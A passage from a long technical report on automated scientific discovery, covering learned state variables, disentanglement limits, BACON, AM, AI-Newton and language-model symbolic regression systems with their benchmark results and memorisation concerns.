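| Swing stick (a two-armed desk toy), filmed | 4 | 4.89 | 4 |
| Elastic double pendulum, simulated | 6 | 5.34 | 6 |

The last column depends on knowledge of mechanics, although Chen and colleagues' abstract describes the method as needing no prior knowledge of the underlying physics. They rounded to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. Ordinary rounding would have given the wrong answer, 5, for each of the last three systems. The swing stick's estimate only narrowly rounded to the right number, since it had an uncertainty of 0.33 and any value above 5 would have become 6.

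The double pendulum's four variables were hard to interpret. Two of them loosely matched the angles of the arms, according to Columbia Engineering (2022), the researchers' own school. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but Chen said that "nothing seemed to match perfectly".

The variables did contain much of the relevant information. A small network, trained on labelled examples to translate them into familiar variables, recovered the two angles with errors of about 10 degrees, though its errors for the angular velocities were large. The variables also improved long-term prediction. When a network with a wide layer received its own predictions as input, the frames soon blurred or lost the pendulum. Passing the predictions through the four variables kept the pendulum recognisable for much longer, because four numbers can encode few images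 that are not of a pendulum.

Chen and colleagues then turned to systems whose state variables nobody has agreed on. Columbia Engineering reports counts of 8 variables for an air dancer (a figure that a fan keeps moving), 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire. There is no known answer to check these counts against. A real flame has far more than 24 independent motions, so that number can at most describe the visible pattern in a small video. The counts also depend on how people set up the scene. The air dancer soon stood upright at its normal voltage, so the researchers turned the power down to keep it moving irregularly. No one could say what any of the variables were, and Chen and colleagues left translating them into physics for later work.

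Columbia Engineering's announcement also reports that the program found the same number of variables each time it was restarted, but that the variables themselves differed. It suggests that there are alternative ways to describe the universe. The result is much weaker evidence for this idea than it sounds, because different variables would be expected even if every set were a scrambled version of the same angles and velocities.

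### Why accurate prediction does not determine the variables

Udrescu and Tegmark give the general argument. Let *E* be the encoder, *D* the decoder and *U* the rule that moves the latent variables forward in time. Choose any invertible function *f*, meaning one that can be undone exactly, and replace the three parts as follows:

- *E* becomes *f*(*E*), so the encoder scrambles its output.
- *D* becomes *D*(*f*⁻¹), so the decoder unscrambles before it draws the frame.
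- *U* becomes *f*(*U*(*f*⁻¹)), so the rule unscrambles, takes a step and scrambles again.

The new network makes exactly the same predictions as the old one. The one-metre pendulum from the previous section, with angle *θ* and angular velocity *ω*, obeys

d*θ*/d*t* = *ω* and d*ω*/d*t* = −9.8 sin *θ*.

Now define *u* = *θ* + *ω*³ and *v* = *ω*. The angle can be recovered as *u* − *v*³, so no information is lost. The equations become

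d*u*/d*t* = *v* − 29.4*v*² sin(*u* − *v*³) and d*v*/d*t* = −9.8 sin(*u* − *v*³).

When the pendulum is at 30° (0.524 radians) and moving at 2 radians per second, *u* is 8.524 and *v* is 2. The decoder computes 8.524 − 2³ = 0.524 and draws the pendulum in the right place. The network works with plain numbers, so it can add quantities with different units, though a physicist would object. The equations are longer, but training only for accuracy doesn't favor short ones. Udrescu and Tegmark add that complicated solutions greatly outnumber simple ones, so a network will find a complicated one by default.

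Not every pair of quantities can serve as state variables. Chen and colleagues suggest kinetic and potential energy as alternative state variables for a pendulum, but its state cannot be recovered from them. A pendulum moving at a given speed has the same two energies at 30° to the left and 30° to the right, and in either direction of motion, so four states share the same pair of values. In a later paper from the same group, *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition*, Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024) attribute the difficulty to the non-uniqueness of state variables, even in simple systems.

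Requiring the latent variables to vary independently of one another is not enough to rule out scrambled variables. This requirement is a common approach to disentanglement, the attempt to make each latent variable correspond to one underlying factor, such as an object's size or colour. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for any two or more independent factors with a smooth enough distribution, infinitely many invertible functions mix every factor into every latent variable and leave the overall distribution unchanged.

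The simplest case is two independent factors that follow bell curves of equal width. Their scatter plot is a round cloud, which looks the same after a turn of 45 degrees, even though each new axis is an equal mixture of both factors. Since the original and mixed factors can produce identical observations, no method that has only the observations can tell which factors are the original ones. The theorem also covers distributions that are not round, where the mixing functions are less obvious.

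Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six disentanglement methods on seven sets of images with known factors. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good networks without using the known factors. In its pendulum test, SciNet used one of these six methods and separated damping from the spring constant. The theorem implies that independence alone cannot explain this result, so something else about the network or the data must have favoured it.

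### What can narrow the choice

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues applies to isolated observations and arbitrary ways of generating them, and they do not conclude from it that disentanglement is impossible in practice. They point to labels, known relations between observations and the order of frames in a video as sources of further information. The pendulum shows how several kinds of information can help.

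Interventions, meaning deliberate changes to the system, can rule out most scrambled variables. A tap on the pendulum abruptly changes *ω* but not *θ*. If training requires a tap to change only one latent variable, *u* and *v* are ruled out because both depend on *ω*. The latent variable that stays fixed must depend on *θ* alone. If an experimenter can also move the pendulum to a new angle without changing its velocity, the other latent variable must depend on *ω* alone. That leaves only rescaled versions, such as *θ*³ in place of *θ*. But each intervention must change one variable without changing the other, and it is hard to choose such interventions without already having some idea of what the variables are.

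Time order gives a different constraint. A designer can require one latent variable to be the rate of change of the other, which also excludes *u* and *v*. It does not exclude *w* = *θ*³ paired with the rate of change of *w*. A preference for short equations does, because the law for *θ* is

d²*θ*/d*t*² = −9.8 sin *θ*,

whereas the law for *w* is

d²*w*/d*t*² = (2/3)(d*w*/d*t*)²/*w* − 29.4*w*^(2/3) sin(*w*^(1/3)).

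Champion and colleagues built this preference, often called sparsity, into their network. Whether a law is short depends on the library, however. If the library contains only polynomials, the pendulum has no exact short law in terms of *θ*, but it has one in terms of *s* = sin *θ*, *c* = cos *θ* and *ω*: d*s*/d*t* = *cω*, d*c*/d*t* = −*sω* and d*ω*/d*t* = −9.8*s*. A different library can therefore lead to different variables, and even a different number of them.

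Data from several environments can also help, as they did with the five rocket experiments. Moving the pendulum to the Moon changes the 9.8. That alters only one of the two equations in *θ* and *ω*, but both equations in *u* and *v*. A program that prefers variables for which few equations change between environments would therefore choose *θ* and *ω*. This preference assumes that the environments differ in only a few respects, which is reasonable for a pendulum on the Moon but can fail in biology, where one change often has many effects.

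Posner and colleagues (2026) argue that designers have to build such pressures into training because they cannot count on extracting good variables from a finished network. Their examples from biology are mixed. Researchers have found features inside protein models that match binding sites and other known structures. But in Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells, the internal patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes regulate which. Even the successes depended on biologists recognising concepts they already had. A feature that matched nothing familiar would be as hard to interpret as the double pendulum's two unexplained variables.

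The networks in this section produce variables that were not in their input, which most symbolic regression programs cannot do. But they always return a list of numbers of a fixed length, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) still lists as an unresolved challenge getting a machine to change its own representational language and invent concepts that its designers did not specify. The learned variables are also hard to reuse. Anyone can measure the angle of any pendulum with a protractor, but an encoder measures its variable only in images like those it was trained on. Champion and colleagues acknowledge that their encoders may fail on data far from the training set, and suggest retraining the network while keeping the terms of the equation. The form of the law then carries over to the new data, but the network has to relearn how to measure the variables.

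## Programs that define new quantities and reuse them

An encoder's variables are hard to reuse on other problems. A program that writes each new quantity as a formula or a measuring procedure can store the definition and apply it elsewhere. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, point out that BACON treats terms it has defined the same way as observed ones. It can therefore form products of ratios and ratios of products, which is how it reached Kepler's third law.

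### How BACON.4 found specific heat

Langley and Zytkow's main example is the mixing of two liquids at different temperatures. BACON.4, the predecessor of BACON.5, could choose the two substances, their masses *M*₁ and *M*₂, and their initial temperatures *T*₁ and *T*₂, and then read the final temperature *T*_f.

It started with water in both containers and changed one quantity at a time. Varying *T*₂ gave a straight line, *T*_f = *aT*₂ + *b*. The program then repeated the experiment at other values of *T*₁ and treated *a* and *b* as new columns of data. It found that *a* stayed the same and *b* was proportional to *T*₁. After doing the same for the two masses, it had the law for water:

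*T*_f = (*M*₁*T*₁ + *M*₂*T*₂) / (*M*₁ + *M*₂).

Next it put other substances in the second container. The law kept its form, but one coefficient changed. In physical terms, this coefficient is the number of kilograms of the second substance that have as much effect on the final temperature as one kilogram of the first. The specific heats that Langley and Zytkow quote give these values:

| Second substance | First substance is water | First substance is mercury |
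|---|---|---|
| Water | 1 | 0.0332 |
| Mercury | 30.1 | 1 |
| Ethyl alcohol | 2.19 | 0.0728 |

BACON.4 cannot put a name such as "mercury" into an equation, so it posits a numerical property of substances and sets each substance's value to its coefficient in the middle column. At this point, the law linking that coefficient to the property is circular. But two other coefficients also turn out to be proportional to the stored values, which the definition did not guarantee.

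A harder check comes when mercury goes into the first container. Every number in the right-hand column is 0.0332 times the stored one. BACON.4 therefore drops the condition that the first substance must be water, and keeps one number for each substance. It then uses the same numbers for whatever is in the first container, so it does not need a second property. (The stored numbers are the reciprocals of the specific heats in textbooks, which work equally well.)

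BACON.5's analysis of batteries and wires followed the same steps, but that test was easy in one respect, because Langley and colleagues had calculated the currents from voltages and resistances they had chosen, without adding noise. The program gave the three batteries the values 1, 1.1444 and 1.6003, which are exactly the ratios of the chosen voltages. Any program that looked for one number per battery and one per wire would have found a perfect fit.

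### Atomic weights from common divisors

BACON.5 had a further rule for posited quantities. Before copying a set of values, it checked whether they were all whole-number multiples of some common divisor. Langley and colleagues tested the rule on chemical data, where each value is the weight of an element that goes into a gas, divided by the volume of the gas. These are six of the nine rows:

| Element | Compound | Weight/volume | Divisor | Whole number |
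|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | Water | 0.0892 | 0.0446 | 2 |
| Hydrogen | Ammonia | 0.1338 | 0.0446 | 3 |
| Nitrogen | Ammonia | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Nitrogen | Nitrous oxide | 1.250 | 0.625 | 2 |
| Oxygen | Nitrous oxide | 0.715 | 0.715 | 1 |
| Oxygen | Carbon dioxide | 1.430 | 0.715 | 2 |

In these rows, each whole number is the number of atoms of the element in one molecule of the compound. The three divisors are in the ratio 1 : 14 : 16, which gives the relative atomic weights of hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. The chemist Stanislao Cannizzaro pointed out this regularity in 1860.

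The program had no concept of an atom, so people had to make the step from "these weights come in whole multiples" to "matter comes in indivisible pieces". The numbers also depend on which compounds are in the table. BACON.5 had ammonia and two other compounds of hydrogen, and the values for those two were both 0.0892. Without ammonia, the divisor would have been 0.0892, and hydrogen would have seemed twice as heavy compared with the other elements.

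### AM and the invention of numbers

Douglas Lenat's 1970s program AM defined mathematical concepts and reused them. According to Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, it began with about 100 elementary concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try. It kept a ranked list of small tasks, with the reasons for doing each. In an hour it rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers. It also rediscovered the theorem that a whole number can be factored into primes in only one way.

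Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, reconstructs how AM got from lists to numbers and then to a famous conjecture:

1. AM had a definition of equality for lists, written in the programming language Lisp. Two lists are equal if their first elements match and the remaining lists are equal. A looser definition ignores what the elements are and tests only whether the lists have the same length.
2. A heuristic called CANONIZE looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length equal. It found one by replacing every element with the symbol T, so that (*a*, *b*, *c*) becomes (T, T, T). Lenat named these lists "Numbers".
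3. AM restricted its list operations to the new lists. Joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) gives five Ts, so joining lists became addition.
4. It noticed that the factors of some numbers form a pair, as 1 and 7 do for 7, and defined the numbers with this property. These are the primes.
5. It restricted addition to primes, noticed that the results were even numbers, and proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

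Each step uses a concept from an earlier one. Haase calls this the cycle of discovery, and argues that a program stops when it produces concepts that its own rules cannot work on. CANONIZE, which AM used once, was a rule that could not work on its own results. It recognised only groupings produced by simple changes to a list, such as reordering or deleting elements, and a list of identical Ts has too little structure for it to group again. Haase adds that AM never represented the number three as the class of all three-element lists. Lenat made that connection when he named the concept. Haase's own program, Cyrano, did build such classes, but in 1987 it had not yet made the further discoveries he expected from them.

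Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AM's techniques were obscure despite the program's impressive performance. Some of the published heuristics relied on phrases such as "structurally similar" without defining them. Another heuristic raised the priority of anything the user had recently mentioned, so a user who recognised a promising concept could steer the program towards it. Lenat accepted many of the detailed criticisms, and replied that a basic source of AM's power was its ability to write and test very small Lisp programs.

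That reply fits a diagnosis Lenat had published in 1983 in *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts*. AM made new concepts by mechanically altering Lisp code, for example by composing two functions or removing an argument. The results were often good mathematics because Lisp and mathematics are closely related. When Lenat applied the same alterations to heuristics, hoping the program would learn better ones, they almost always produced useless rules.

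Lenat called the match between AM's language and its subject fortuitous. For AM's successor, EURISKO, he deliberately created a match by designing a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, so that a small change to one part usually made sense. EURISKO found some useful heuristics and designs. Lenat also hoped it would improve its own control procedure, but its attempts always introduced bugs. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown concluded that representation has a "crucial and unique role" in forming theories, and asked where the meaning of the discovered concepts lies. In AM's case, part of the credit for the natural numbers belongs to the people who designed Lisp, and part to Lenat, who recognised a row of Ts as a number.

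### AI-Newton's store of concepts

AI-Newton, from Peking University, applies the same approach to mechanics. It works on a collection of simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes, and *AI-Newton* describes a store of knowledge with three layers:

- **Symbols** are the names and operations that the program may use in a formula.
- **Concepts** are definitions. Velocity, for example, is d*x*/d*t* for every ball. For a lasting property of an object, such as mass, the definition is a recipe that names an experiment, the place of the object in it and the quantity to read off.
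- **Laws** state that some expression stays constant or equals zero. A specific law covers one experiment, and a general law covers several.

The program works in trials, each of which concentrates on one experiment:

1. A recommender chooses the experiment and a few concepts from the store.
2. The program searches for simple relations among those concepts. It also tries to extend general laws that it already has.
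3. It deletes any law that follows from simpler ones. If it knows that a ball's velocity is constant, for instance, it does not need to record that the square of the velocity is constant too.
4. It turns conserved quantities into new concepts, and checks whether a new specific law also holds in other experiments. If it does, the law becomes a general one.

The recommender has to balance experiments that have recently been productive against those it has neglected. It gives each experiment the score

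*V* = *R* + √(1/(1 + *N*)),

where *N* is the number of times it has chosen the experiment and *R* is a record of past rewards. *R* shrinks to a tenth at each update before the program adds the latest reward. Suppose an experiment pays off with a reward of 1 on its third trial, after two failures. Its score is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the program is likely to return to it. If the next trial finds nothing, the score falls to 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, below the 0.71 of an experiment that the program has tried only once and without success.

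The recommender scores groups of up to three concepts in a similar way, and a small neural network learns how much weight to give their past rewards. Each trial also has a time limit, which the program relaxes only when it has stopped learning from the experiments it can finish. This makes it work through simple experiments before complicated ones.

### Repairing a law with an added term

When a general law holds in several experiments but fails in the current one, AI-Newton searches for a simple term to add to the law. Its designers call this plausible reasoning, because the revised law is a reasonable guess that still has to pass tests.

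Energy is the clearest case. When balls collide elastically, the total of *mv*², which is twice the kinetic energy, is the same before and after, and AI-Newton proposes this as a general law. The law fails for a ball on a spring. Suppose a 2-kilogram ball is attached to a spring of stiffness *k* = 50 newtons per metre and moves at 3 metres per second as it passes the point where the spring is at its natural length.

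| Extension *x* | Speed | *mv*² | *kx*² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 3.00 m/s | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.4 m | 2.24 m/s | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.6 m | 0 m/s | 0 | 18 | 18 |

Adding *kx*² restores the law. Collisions without springs still obey it, because the new term is absent there. In the same way the program added terms for gravity near the Earth's surface and for gravitation between celestial bodies. Newton's second law grew through similar additions, starting from acceleration. For one direction and two of the forces, it reads

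*ma*ₓ + (∇*V*ₖ)ₓ + (∇*V*_g)ₓ = 0,

where *V*ₖ and *V*_g are the potential energies of the spring and of gravity, and ∇ gives the rate at which each changes with position.

A general law of this kind greatly reduces the amount of searching. For a ball tied to a spring on a slope, the full equation of motion contains the slope's direction in three dimensions and would be very hard for symbolic regression to find. AI-Newton derives it by substituting the experiment's details into the short general law. AI-Newton can also define the spring's stiffness in one experiment and then use it to correct a law in another, whereas AI-Noether could supply a missing axiom only for quantities already in the theory.

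AI-Newton therefore looks for a new term when the total of the known energy terms changes, but its designers wrote that rule. They also tested it only where it was bound to work, because all the forces in the experiments are elastic or gravitational, and each has a potential energy that depends only on the objects' positions. The energy lost to friction depends on the path an object has taken, so no term built from its present position could restore the total.

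### Two ways to measure mass

AI-Newton adds mass to its store by hanging a ball from a standard spring and recording how far the spring stretches. In other runs, it defined mass by attaching a ball to a spring and measuring how fast the ball oscillates. The stretch measures gravitational mass, which is how strongly gravity pulls on the ball, and the oscillation measures inertial mass, which is how strongly the ball resists acceleration.

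Take a spring with a stiffness of 98 newtons per metre.

| Ball | Stretch | Oscillation rate *ω* | 1/*ω*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 10 cm | 9.9 radians/s | 0.0102 |
| 2 kg | 20 cm | 7.0 radians/s | 0.0204 |

Both the stretch and 1/*ω*² double from one ball to the other, so either can serve as a measure of mass. According to *AI-Newton*, the program detects that the two definitions agree numerically and keeps only one.

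The search did discover this agreement, because the program's definitions don't require a ball that stretches the spring twice as far to have twice the value of 1/*ω*². But the data guaranteed the agreement, since they come from a simulator that solves the equations of Newtonian mechanics, where the same *m* appears in both roles. The program then discards the second definition as redundant, whereas Einstein thought the same agreement needed an explanation.

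### "Without prior physical knowledge"

*AI-Newton*'s subtitle describes the system as working "without prior physical knowledge". On 46 experiments, with at most 1,200 trials per run, it found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average. Nobody gave it mass, force or energy, or any equation of motion. Its designers did supply the following:

| What the designers supplied | What this contributes |
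|---|---|
| Types of object, such as balls, springs and slopes | Properties belong to whole objects |
| Coordinates, distances, lengths and a clock | Positions and times that are already measured and comparable |
| A category for intrinsic properties, with a place for a standard object | The general form of mass and stiffness |
| A category for universal constants | The general form of the gravitational constant |
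| Arithmetic, whole-number powers, derivatives and gradients | Velocity, acceleration, and force as a change in potential energy |
| Two forms of law: an expression is constant, or it is zero | Conservation laws and equations of motion |
| 46 experiments, including a single ball in free fall and a ball hanging from a spring | Simple settings in which each new quantity shows up almost alone |

Some of these items, such as the gradient, contain a lot of physics. On a slope, a ball's height can be rewritten in terms of its other coordinates, which changes the result of an ordinary gradient. The designers therefore defined a special gradient that picks out the part of gravity acting along the slope. The category of intrinsic properties matters even more. Without it, the program could still find regularities in single experiments, but it could not store a ball's mass and reuse it in other experiments.

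The subtitle is therefore too strong. AI-Newton starts without the contents of Newtonian mechanics, but it does start with many of the kinds of quantity and law that mechanics uses. Within those limits it is impressively flexible. It found concepts in different orders in different runs, and removing experiments at random did not stop it from finding the important laws, unless the missing experiments were very basic ones such as uniform motion. It also goes further than BACON, which received separate, carefully chosen variables for each law and did not have to build one body of mechanics that covered dozens of experiments.

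LaSR, a 2024 extension of PySR, stores concepts as plain English descriptions rather than formulas. A language model describes what the best formulas so far have in common, then uses these descriptions to guide its proposals for new ones. A description such as "the answer probably involves an inverse-square term" can shorten a search considerably. But it has no numerical value for any particular object, so nobody can measure it or put it into an equation. It works more like one of AM's heuristics than like a quantity such as mass.

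### When a concept pays for itself

A program that can define concepts will soon have too many, so it needs a rule for deciding which to keep. One widely used principle, minimum description length, is to prefer whatever gives the shortest total description of the data. Under this principle, a program should accept a new concept only if defining it adds less length to the description than using it removes.

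Defining a quantity saves symbols by replacing a long expression with a short name. If an expression of *n* symbols appears *k* times, writing it out each time takes *kn* symbols. Naming it takes *n* + 1 symbols for the definition and *k* for the uses. For an expression of five symbols, such as *m* × *v* × *v*, a name saves symbols by the second use, reducing the total from 10 to 8. An expression of three symbols takes 6 either way when used twice, so a name saves symbols only from the third use.

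A posited quantity saves bits mostly by shortening the description of the data. Specific heat, like mass, replaces a ratio for every pair of substances with one number for each substance except the one used as the unit. Suppose each number takes 10 bits and defining specific heat takes 100.

| Substances | Ratios without the concept | Numbers with it | Bits saved | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
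| 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | No |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 60 | No |
| 7 | 21 | 6 | 150 | Yes |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 360 | Yes |

The rule excludes arbitrary inventions, which add numbers without removing any, but it has two weaknesses. It counts only the data already in hand, so with three substances it rejects a concept that would become very useful later. The length of a definition also depends on the language. In BACON, attaching a number to each label takes a single step, so the definition might take 10 bits instead of 100, and the concept would save enough bits to make up for its definition with four substances. The rule can therefore compare concepts within a language, but the result partly depends on what the designers made easy to express.

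AI-Newton adds concepts more readily, since it treats any conserved quantity as a candidate. That is one reason it ends up with more concepts than general laws. Another is that it has no vectors, so it has three concepts of velocity, one for each direction, instead of the single concept a physicist uses.

### Signs that the language is too small

AI-Newton stores the same definition of velocity three times, changing only *x*, *y* and *z*, and the laws that use it repeat the same pattern. A person who saw this would look for a single quantity with a direction. AI-Newton cannot introduce one without a change of language, because its symbols stand for single numbers. Its designers suggest adding vectors to the language themselves in a later version.

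Physical units can show more directly that a variable is missing. Langley and Zytkow describe COPER, a program from 1986 that used units to check whether its list of variables was complete and, if it was not, to search for unobserved ones. For example, a table for a falling stone might give only distances in metres and times in seconds. No product or ratio of the two is free of units, so a law that relates them must contain another quantity, measured in metres per second squared, which is the acceleration due to gravity. The check cannot detect a missing variable that has no units, such as an angle or a coefficient of friction.

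The limits of a law can also contain a clue. FAHRENHEIT, a successor to BACON, tested how far each law extended and treated the limits as new quantities, for which it then sought laws. When it mixed 5 kilograms of mercury with 0.1 kilograms of water, it found that the mixing law held only when the mercury's initial temperature lay between

−0.6*T*_w and 160 − 0.6*T*_w,

where *T*_w is the initial temperature of the water in degrees Celsius. For water at 30 °C, that means between −18 °C and 142 °C.

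The two formulas have the same slope, so the mercury's temperature plus 0.6*T*_w equals 0 at one limit and 160 at the other. Dividing this sum by 1.6 gives the final temperature of the mixture, so the limits are at 0 °C and 100 °C, where water freezes and boils. FAHRENHEIT had measured the final temperature in every experiment, but its search for limits covered only the quantities it could set in advance. It therefore described the limits correctly with two formulas but could not express them more simply as two fixed final temperatures.

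## Language models as sources of equations and hypotheses

BACON, PySR and AI-Newton contain only the scientific knowledge that their designers wrote into them. A language model also retains much of the information in its training text about bacteria, springs and chemical reactions, and it can use this to propose equations. Its guesses are therefore better than those of a program that mutates formulas at random, but it is hard to tell whether the model discovered an equation or recalled it from its training text.

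### Equations written as code

Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, introduced a design that many later systems build on. A language model chooses the form of the equation and a numerical optimiser chooses the constants. Each round has four steps:

1. The program sends the model a short description of the problem, the names and meanings of the variables, the code that will score the answer, and two of the better equations so far. In the first round the only example is a simple linear equation.
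2. The model writes four new equations as short Python functions, with placeholders for the constants.
3. The optimiser fits the constants to the data. The program discards any function that crashes or runs for too long.
4. The program scores each function by its average squared error and stores those that improve on earlier ones. It draws the examples for later prompts from this store, favouring accurate and short functions.

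For a weight on a spring, the model might first propose an acceleration of −*p*₁*x* − *p*₂*v*, which is a spring force plus ordinary friction. If the best values of *p*₁ and *p*₂ still leave a large error, a later proposal might replace *v* with *v*³. The model never has to do the arithmetic, which language models of that time did badly.

Shojaee and colleagues removed parts of the loop to see which ones mattered, using an invented oscillator and GPT-3.5. In this table, always guessing the average would give an error of 1.

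| Version | Error within the range of the data | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 0.0000002 | 0.00004 |
| No refinement from earlier scores | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| The model also writes the constants | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The language model was therefore a poor equation finder by itself, and most of the accuracy came from testing its guesses against data.

Code also enlarges the hypothesis space. In the collision puzzle, an ordinary expression tree needed about twenty nodes and two lists of masses. A Python function can keep one list *m*, look up both balls in it, and return −(*m*[first]/*m*[second]) × Δ*v*. This makes a posited quantity very easy to express, but a language model could also recall the formula from a physics textbook.

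### What the names of the variables supply

The column headings alone can tell a language model a great deal.

| Column headings | What a model can infer before any fitting |
|---|---|
| *x*1, *x*2, *x*3, *y* | Nothing about the subject |
| position, velocity, time, acceleration | Probably a driving force, a damping force and a restoring force |
| mass 1, mass 2, distance, force | Newton's law of gravitation, apart from the constant |

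Researchers can easily give variables neutral names. For example, the prompts in *DIGEST* (2026) call the inputs *x*1 and *x*2 and the output *y*. LLM-SR's accuracy fell considerably when Shojaee and colleagues removed the description of the oscillator and its variables from the prompt.

Their test on the growth of *E. coli* bacteria shows how much prior knowledge can help. Biologists usually model the growth rate as a product of four factors: population, nutrients, temperature and acidity. The researchers kept this structure and invented new formulas for temperature and acidity. Outside the range of the data, LLM-SR with the model Mixtral had an error of 0.0037, while every conventional program that could handle the problem had an error above 1. LLM-SR needed about 2,500 rounds, and the conventional programs ran for more than two million.

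The advantage was much smaller on the one problem with real measurements, of how aluminium stretches at different temperatures. LLM-SR's best error outside the range was 0.052, against 0.130 for PySR. This problem has no accepted theoretical formula, so the language model had less to start from in its training text.

Scientists use such knowledge too, but it becomes leakage when the headings let the model recall the whole answer. On the Feynman equations, LLM-SR reached very small errors in fewer than 20 rounds. Mixtral assigned these equations a higher probability than the invented ones. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models were largely reciting the Feynman equations.

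### A benchmark against memorised formulas

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, built 239 problems to make recitation harder. The benchmark has two parts.

**LSR-Transform** contains 111 rearranged Feynman equations. The designers took a known formula, chose one of its inputs and solved for it. For example, the formula for relativistic mass, *m* = *m*₀/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), could become

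*v* = *c*√(1 − *m*₀²/*m*²).

The second form describes the same physics but is rarer in textbooks. The designers dropped problems that a language model could solve without data. They kept each problem's description and the meanings of its variables because the methods under test rely on them.

LSR-Synth contains 128 problems from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, each of which combines familiar terms with invented ones. For example, an equation for the speed of a chemical reaction might combine the familiar term −*kA*, where *A* is a concentration, with the invented term *kA*²/(1 + *βA*⁴). GPT-4o proposed both kinds of term and judged whether the resulting equation was novel, and two experts checked that it was plausible. These equations are new, but they describe nothing in nature, so they contain no undiscovered scientific concept.

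The main measure was symbolic accuracy, the share of problems for which a program found the right form of the equation. GPT-4o judged this too, ignoring the values of constants, and agreed with human judges on 94.6% of a sample. LLM-SR did best on LSR-Transform, with 31.5%. On LSR-Synth, the best combination of program and model recovered about 13.5% of the equations across all four sciences. The headline figure of 28.1% was LaSR's result on materials science alone.

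Fitting the data was much easier than finding the formula. With one language model, LaSR, the extension of PySR that stores concepts in English, predicted to within 10% on half of the LSR-Transform problems but found the right form for only 6% of them.

Scores have since risen quickly. In *SR-Scientist*, Xia, Sun and Liu (2025) gave the language model tools and let it plan its own work. Their agent can write code to inspect the data, study where an equation goes wrong, and try another, for up to 25 turns at a time. It keeps its best equations for the next attempt. In *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced HarnessSR, which automatically searches for the best prompts and division of labour between agents. The table gives the share of LSR-Synth problems on which each system's predictions were within 1%.

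| System | Language model | Share within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | None | 29.5% |
| LLM-SR | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.2% |
| LLM-SR | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 41.1% |
| SR-Scientist | GPT-OSS-120B | 63.6% |
| HarnessSR | Average over three models | 61.3% |

LLM-SR with GPT-OSS-120B did slightly worse than PySR, which uses no language model. GPT-OSS-120B did more than twice as well when it could analyse the data itself.

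LSR-Transform has held up less well as a safeguard against memorisation. A capable model can recall the textbook formula, rearrange it, and use the data only to check the result. Xia and colleagues left it out of their main tests because the error on nearly half of the problems was already very small after the first iteration. *A-SR* (2026) warns that the rearranged equations keep recognisable patterns and that the task descriptions still supply information. By August 2026, the agents in *AutoSR* (2026) had recovered six selected LSR-Transform equations, taking between 6 and 16 minutes on each.

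### SRHarness with and without names

SRHarness, from Tsinghua University, is a different system from HarnessSR. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart), in *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), describes it as a set of supports around a language model. It provides standard tools for analysis, fitting and formula search, keeps a lasting record of candidate equations with the evidence for each, and controls when the search continues, branches or restarts. Its developers also tested it on a version of LSR-Transform that omitted the scientific background and the meanings of the variables.

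| System | Recovered with names and context | Recovered without them |
|---|---|---|
| SRHarness, DeepSeek-v4-flash | 93.69% (104 of 111) | 72.97% (81) |
| SR-Scientist | 62.16% (69) | 39.64% (44) |
| Codex, DeepSeek-v4-flash | Not reported | 20.72% (23) |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 68.47% (76) |

Codex is OpenAI's general coding agent.

SRHarness recovered 23 fewer of the 111 equations when names and context were removed. The exact drop is uncertain because the full system recovered 79.28% in a separate experiment on the anonymised problems, which would make the drop 16. Either way, the system found most of the equations from numbers alone, so memory prompted by names and context cannot explain most of its score.

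The 23 problems are not necessarily ones SRHarness had memorised, because a heading such as "speed" also reveals a column's units, and units help even a solver with no memory of physics. Some of the Feynman equations follow from dimensional analysis alone. Removing the names therefore removes legitimate evidence as well as clues to a memorised answer. A version that kept the units and hid everything else would help to separate the two effects.

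The 72.97% score doesn't measure discovery without prior knowledge either. The hidden formulas are still textbook physics with one variable moved, and a model can recognise a familiar shape, such as the square root of one minus a ratio of squares, from patterns in the data. The table also contains every column needed for the answer and no distractors from the rest of physics. The score reflects the whole system, not just the language model. With the same language model, Codex recovered 58 fewer anonymised problems than SRHarness, a much larger difference than the one between named and anonymised problems. Some of the credit must go to the search tools, but measuring how much would require running them without a language model.

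All 111 answers are formulas in given variables, the second step on the scale at the start of this report. SRHarness now also does very well on LSR-Synth, where Machine Heart reports that it reaches 92.4% accuracy outside the range of the training data with a newer model, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, close to Codex with GPT-6-Astra. Finding a formula is becoming routine when someone has supplied the right variables. The same Tsinghua group's MechBench, which requires the mechanism as well as the formula, is much harder for current agents.

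### Hypotheses from separate literatures

Most scientific hypotheses are sentences rather than equations, and programs were helping to find them long before language models existed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that two groups of medical papers together suggested that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's disease, in which cold or stress cuts off circulation to the fingers. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other that people with Raynaud's have unusually viscous blood. As King recounts, no publication had directly connected fish oil with the disease.

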